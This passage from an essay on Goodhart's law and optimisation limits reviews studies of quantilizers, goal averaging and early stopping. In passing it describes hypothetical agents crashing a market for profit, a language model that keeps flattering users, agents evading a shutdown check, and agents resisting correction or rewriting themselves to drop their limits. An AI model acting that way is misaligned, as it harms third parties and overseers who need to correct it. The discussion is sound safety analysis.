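Several designs discussed earlier try to avoid maximising by giving an agent a moderate target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to such a target when their instructions contain one. They ran two small, now old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through simple 100-step simulations, repeating each ten times per model.

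In one simulation, models had to keep two quantities close to 100 while both drifted at random. They could add to either, and lost points whenever one strayed more than 10 from its target. Models usually managed a single quantity, but with two they often did well for dozens of steps and then lost control of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15, then 20, 25 and 30 to the second quantity, and kept increasing the amount until it was adding 325 at a time. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. The model earned 325 points for consumption on that step and lost about 110,000 for overshooting.

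In another simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to build up two totals, with diminishing returns for each and a penalty for imbalance. It started by dividing its ten units per step between them, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first.

| Where the ten units go | Points for the increase | Penalty for imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| First total (the model's choice) | 0.9 | −460 |
| Second total | 6.3 | −450 |

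The second option is better in both respects. After every step, the model received separate scores for the two totals and for the imbalance, so it had the information it needed to change its approach. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved performance but didn't prevent the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe this as resembling a runaway optimiser, and in one respect it does, because a quantity that should have stayed bounded grew without limit. But the best-scoring actions were also the intended ones, so there was no faulty proxy to exploit, and an agent that maximised its reward would never have behaved this way. The models may have been pursuing some simpler goal, such as making one number as large as possible.

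Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, as one explanation, that the models may also have been copying their own earlier outputs. This fits the logs well. A run of 15, 20, 25 and 30 is an easy pattern for a text predictor to continue. In a harvesting simulation, GPT-4o mini began repeating 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, which doesn't maximise anything. The paper illustrates the failures with selected runs and gives no overall failure rates, so it is hard to know how common each kind was.

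Whatever the cause, telling these models to aim for a moderate level did not reliably keep them there. The models had the target only in their instructions. An aspiration-based agent is less prone to this failure because its decision procedure recalculates the target at every step.

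## Is it ever rational to optimise less, and how much less?

An agent with accurate beliefs about true value would have no reason to optimise less. It could work out the expected V of each action and take the one with the highest. This would already allow for the proxy's errors, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the agent passes over the top-scoring options and chooses one scoring around 3. Choosing at random couldn't improve on this, because the expected value of a random choice is an average over the possible actions, which can't be higher than the expected value of the best one. On this view, quantilizers and other forms of restraint only make up for bad beliefs, and designers should improve the beliefs instead.

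### Averaging over possible goals

Suppose the trading agent doesn't know whether its users want only money (goal A) or also care about harm to others (goal B). Goal A is the proxy U from the earlier table, and goal B is the true value V. The agent considers A 80% likely and B 20% likely, and maximises the average of the two goals, weighted by those probabilities.

| Plan | Goal A | Goal B | Average |
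|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade carefully | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trade aggressively | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Manipulate the market and cause a crash | 100 | −900 | −100 |

The agent trades cautiously, although it is still a maximiser and thinks its users probably want only money. It avoids the crash as long as it gives goal B a weight above about 9.4%. It also has a strong reason to ask its users which goal is right, because its expected utility would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 81 if it knew the answer before acting, compared with 5.8 if it acts now.

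This depends on how the agent scales the two goals relative to each other. A utility function has no natural unit, so the agent could equally well rescale each goal so that its worst plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. Manipulation would then average 0.8 and aggressive trading 0.24. The agent would crash the market unless it gave goal B a weight of at least 49%.

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong argues that ordinary maximisation can work well if designers put all their knowledge and uncertainty into the goal. His example has 1,005 variables that people might care about, all starting at 0. The agent knows which 5 variables matter, and that 100 of the other 1,000 also matter, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable raises it to √x. Some of the 1,000 uncertain variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment to reach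 the same level. With 40 stiff variables, the agent's best choices are as follows.

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown variable | Each stiff variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 that matter | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 that matter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The agent in the second row still neglects the stiff variables, although about four of them probably matter. The last row adds the assumption that an outcome is only as good as its worst important feature. There is a 99% chance that at least one stiff variable matters, so the agent has to raise them all.

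Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that averaging solves the problem, because an average of several slightly wrong goals is another slightly wrong goal. If every goal is scored from 0 to 1, the true goal is guaranteed to influence the agent's choice only if its weight is more than one half. If its weight is 0.4, the plan that serves it best might average only 0.4, while a plan that scores 0 on it and 1 on every other candidate averages 0.6. Armstrong replies in the comments that this assumes true value is roughly proportional to resources. If losing any key feature sharply reduces value, as in the last row of the table, the agent has much more reason to protect them all.

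An agent could also multiply a plan's scores on the candidate goals instead of adding them, after raising each score to the power of that goal's weight. A plan that scored 0 on any candidate goal would then score 0 overall, though Demski expects this rule to have problems of its own.

### When the right goal is missing

Averaging doesn't protect against a harm that none of the candidate goals includes. Suppose we replace goal B with goal C, which counts money and any costs to the trading firm itself. Manipulation costs the firm 50 in fines, so it is worth 50 under C, and aggressive trading is worth 5. With the same weights, manipulation averages 90 and aggressive trading 5.8. Both A and C rank manipulation first, so the agent crashes the market whatever weights it gives them. It also has no reason to ask which goal is right, because the answer wouldn't change its plan.

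Realisability is the assumption that the truth is among an agent's hypotheses. Demski considers it unrealistic because an agent is a small part of the world it is trying to represent. Armstrong accepts that listing everything people might care about is hard, and adds that an agent may not know whether people want more or less of something.

But the list doesn't have to contain the exact true goal. A commenter on Demski's essay points out that, for each plan the true goal would rule out, the list only needs at least one goal that would rule it out too. In the trading example, a crude goal that gives −1,000 to anything a regulator would prohibit would prevent the crash if it had a weight of 20%. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a more general kind of caution, in which the agent's beliefs allow for losses far larger than any it has seen. When its expected reward falls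 too low, the agent follows a mentor's policy until its confidence recovers. The analysis still assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers.

More data may not reveal that a hypothesis is missing. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses a language model that can answer honestly or flatter the user. The model in effect believes that if one of these usually earns a reward, the other usually doesn't. Suppose flattery earns a reward 60% of the time and honesty 90%. A model that flatters is usually rewarded, so it concludes that honesty would do worse and may keep flattering indefinitely.

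Checking estimates against results can help. If options that an agent values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it can mark down all such options. Demski thinks this largely deals with regressional Goodhart but not extremal Goodhart, because an agent can't learn from experience how wrong it is about options it has rarely tried. The agent's estimate of expected V is therefore itself a proxy, and maximising it brings back Goodhart's law, though probably in a milder form.

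### Errors that nobody can model

The case for restraint is strongest when designers know roughly how large the errors in a proxy goal are but cannot find out where they are. In *Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, Alex Appel calls such a goal "unfixably corrupted". An agent given this proxy can judge each way of choosing actions by its worst result under any true goal consistent with what the agent knows.

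Randomising can then be better than any single action. Suppose two plans both score 6, but one of them hides a harm of 10. An agent that picks one plan has a worst case of −4. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected value of 1, whichever plan is bad. An agent that thought either plan was equally likely to be the bad one would be indifferent between picking one and tossing a coin. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an agent should plan for the worst when it has no good basis for probabilities.

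Taylor's adversarial argument for quantilizers is one case of a more general theorem that Appel proves. Suppose the designers know only that

(average of |U − V|^m under P)^(1/m) ≤ ε,

where m is at least 1. The best worst-case rule has the same form as the earlier one for a limit on Rényi divergence, with a threshold b and a factor of (U − b)^(m − 1) for each action above it.

| What the designers limit | Best rule | Harm the crash could hide if the limit is 0.2 | Actual figure for the trading plans |
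|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (m = 1) | Quantilize | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Root-mean-square error (m = 2) | Favour plans in proportion to U − b | 20 | 10 |
| Largest error (m = ∞) | Maximise over the trader's possible plans | 0.2 | 1,000 |

How much an agent should limit its optimisation therefore depends on what its designers know about the errors. In the trading example, a limit of 0.2 is correct for the average error but badly wrong for the other two measures. Designers who assumed that limit for either of those measures would allow far too much optimisation.

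### Setting q by testing the proxy

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes that designers work out how much to optimise by measuring how well the proxy generalises. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model that gives a probability distribution over the true value of each policy.
2. Test it on policies from the base distribution that it didn't see in training, and calculate an upper limit, B, on its average error. The error is larger the less probability the model gave to the true value.
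3. If the agent makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, its average error is at most about B/q. (The exact formula first adds a constant so that the error can't be negative.)
4. Find the worst true values that this limit allows for each way of choosing, and use the way of choosing whose worst case is best.

A more reliable proxy has a smaller B and so allows more optimisation. In Gillen's toy examples, the resulting rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too uncertain.

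The trading plans show how such a rule behaves with Taylor's simpler limit, k, on the average error.

| Limit on average error, k | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.009 | q = 0.0001, which always causes the crash |
| 0.009 to 0.31 | q = 0.1 |
| 0.31 to 1.31 | q = 0.5 |
| 1.31 to 2.31 | q = 1, which imitates the trader |
| Above 2.31 | Do nothing |

The true average error is 0.2, so the agent should use q = 0.1. An auditor who checked 1,000 decisions and missed the crash would estimate the average error at about 0.1, which still leads to the same choice. But if the auditor also overlooked the harm from aggressive trading, they would estimate the average error at zero, and the agent would crash the market every time.

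Avoiding this takes a lot of data and some idea of how large an error could be. If errors can reach 1,000, an auditor would need to see about 15,000 error-free decisions to be 95% confident that errors add no more than 0.2 to the average. If they can reach a million, the auditor would need to see about 15 million.

Commenters on Gillen's post point out that almost any form of restraint, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some worst-case problem, so what matters is which problem designers actually face. Gillen agrees, but argues that the limit in this version has a clear meaning and that designers can determine it without guessing. For plans with many steps, Gillen suggests choosing each step in light of the earlier ones, so that the probability of the whole plan stays within the limit. A commenter replies that few real plans divide up so neatly, in which case a series of ordinary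 steps could still add up to a very unusual plan.

Gillen's later essay, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), proposes a check on the plan instead of a limit on the search. Someone who wants coffee might tell the agent to put a hot cup on the desk within five minutes, without telling it about other requirements, such as making no loud noises and keeping energy use normal. If the agent's best plan also meets the requirements it wasn't optimising for, it probably isn't exploiting a loophole. If the plan doesn't meet them, the agent shuts down.

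An agent that knew about the check might try to get around it. Gillen therefore wants the agent to pursue the coffee only if the instructions really are sound, so that it has a reason to run the test honestly. Gillen accepts that this could be very difficult to build into an advanced AI. A commenter warns that the check could also reject clever solutions if the requirements held back only describe what people expect a solution to look like. Gillen replies that people should hold back only requirements they actually want met.

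### A limit for general-purpose AI

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for good settings is imperfect.
2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want.
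3. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed, the effect of optimising a proxy very hard depends on the tails of its errors.
4. Nobody can write down the true goal in full, so nobody can check those tails or work out in advance where optimisation becomes harmful.
5. A capable, general-purpose agent would have reasons to resist correction, so the harm could be irreversible.

The paper suggests stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. It doesn't propose a specific limit.

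The weakest part is the claim that serious harm is the plausible default. The paper argues that errors can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves open. That worry is reasonable, but unavoidable errors needn't be heavy-tailed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that Goodhart's law doesn't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that more optimisation always makes things worse. The first step also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The paper gives early stopping as both an example of imperfect optimisation and a remedy, so failing to satisfy an objective perfectly can't be dangerous in itself.

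It is also hard to leave a safety margin before a point that nobody can locate. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. It treats the proxy and the true reward as directions with an angle between them. If designers can put an upper bound on that angle, they can stop training when further progress on the proxy might reduce the true reward. But a commenter on a forum post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning*, objects that the worst failures aren't small errors of approximation. In the earlier cobra example, the proxy eventually didn't even roughly match the goal.

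A weaker version of the paper's conclusion seems right. If the harm could be irreversible, developers should increase optimisation only as far as they have evidence that the proxy still works. They need not avoid optimisation altogether, since Marklund and colleagues prove that the right amount of restraint can still produce valuable results.

### Would the limit last?

People will often have reasons to loosen a limit. In the trading example, each reduction in q raised the average proxy score. If the proxy is the firm's profit and other people bear the cost of a crash, a firm that keeps to q = 0.1 will earn less than a competitor that uses a smaller q. A commenter on Gillen's post worries that each small loosening would do little extra damage, so people wouldn't realise they had gone too far until it was too late.

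However, someone who bore all the harm would have no reason to go below q = 0.1, because that is where the average V is highest. The pressure to lower q therefore comes mainly from people who don't know about the harm or won't bear it. Gillen hopes people will be less tempted to change q if it is calculated than if someone picks it by hand. Making firms liable for the harm would also help, but less when a disaster is rare and would cost more than the firm could pay. For such disasters, outside inspection before anyone uses the system seems more promising.

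A restrained system can also become part of a larger search. Suppose someone runs a quantilizer with q = 0.1 a hundred times and keeps the plan with the highest proxy score. Each run has a 0.1% chance of proposing the crash, so the whole process has nearly a 10% chance of choosing it. The increases from the two rounds of selection multiply, so a plan can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was for the trader. It is best to apply the limit to the whole process. For example, someone who wants the best of five runs should use q = 0.5 in each to keep the total increase to 10 times. But this requires control over everything that people build around the agent, which developers give up when they let anyone download a model.

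The agent itself might also remove the limit. Armstrong argued that satisficers would do this. If the agent's goal is an ordinary utility function, it gains by rewriting itself to take the best action every time. Appel proves that an agent planning for the worst case over a set of goals doesn't have this incentive, provided it updates those goals correctly as it learns. This update is demanding because it depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

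A commenter on Appel's essay argues that even an ordinary quantilizer is stable in this sense if its error limit is correct. A plan to build a harmful maximiser must then be very rare under the base distribution, because otherwise the average error would exceed the limit. Such a limit is hard to obtain, since plans to build optimisers may make up most of the highest-scoring plans in a broad base distribution. The commenter suggests drawing conservative boundaries around familiar situations and having the agent assume that things could be much worse outside them. A drawback is that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from taking the world outside those boundaries.

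Restraint may not need to last forever. In early 2023, Gillen expected to use the first very capable AI, while it was still restrained, to help researchers find a more permanent solution. Gillen has since said that most of these earlier writings don't represent Gillen's current views on how difficult alignment is. The plan would reduce how long the limit has to hold, but it would also require the agent to solve a problem that people haven't solved, and a quantilizer that imitates people may need a very small q to do that.
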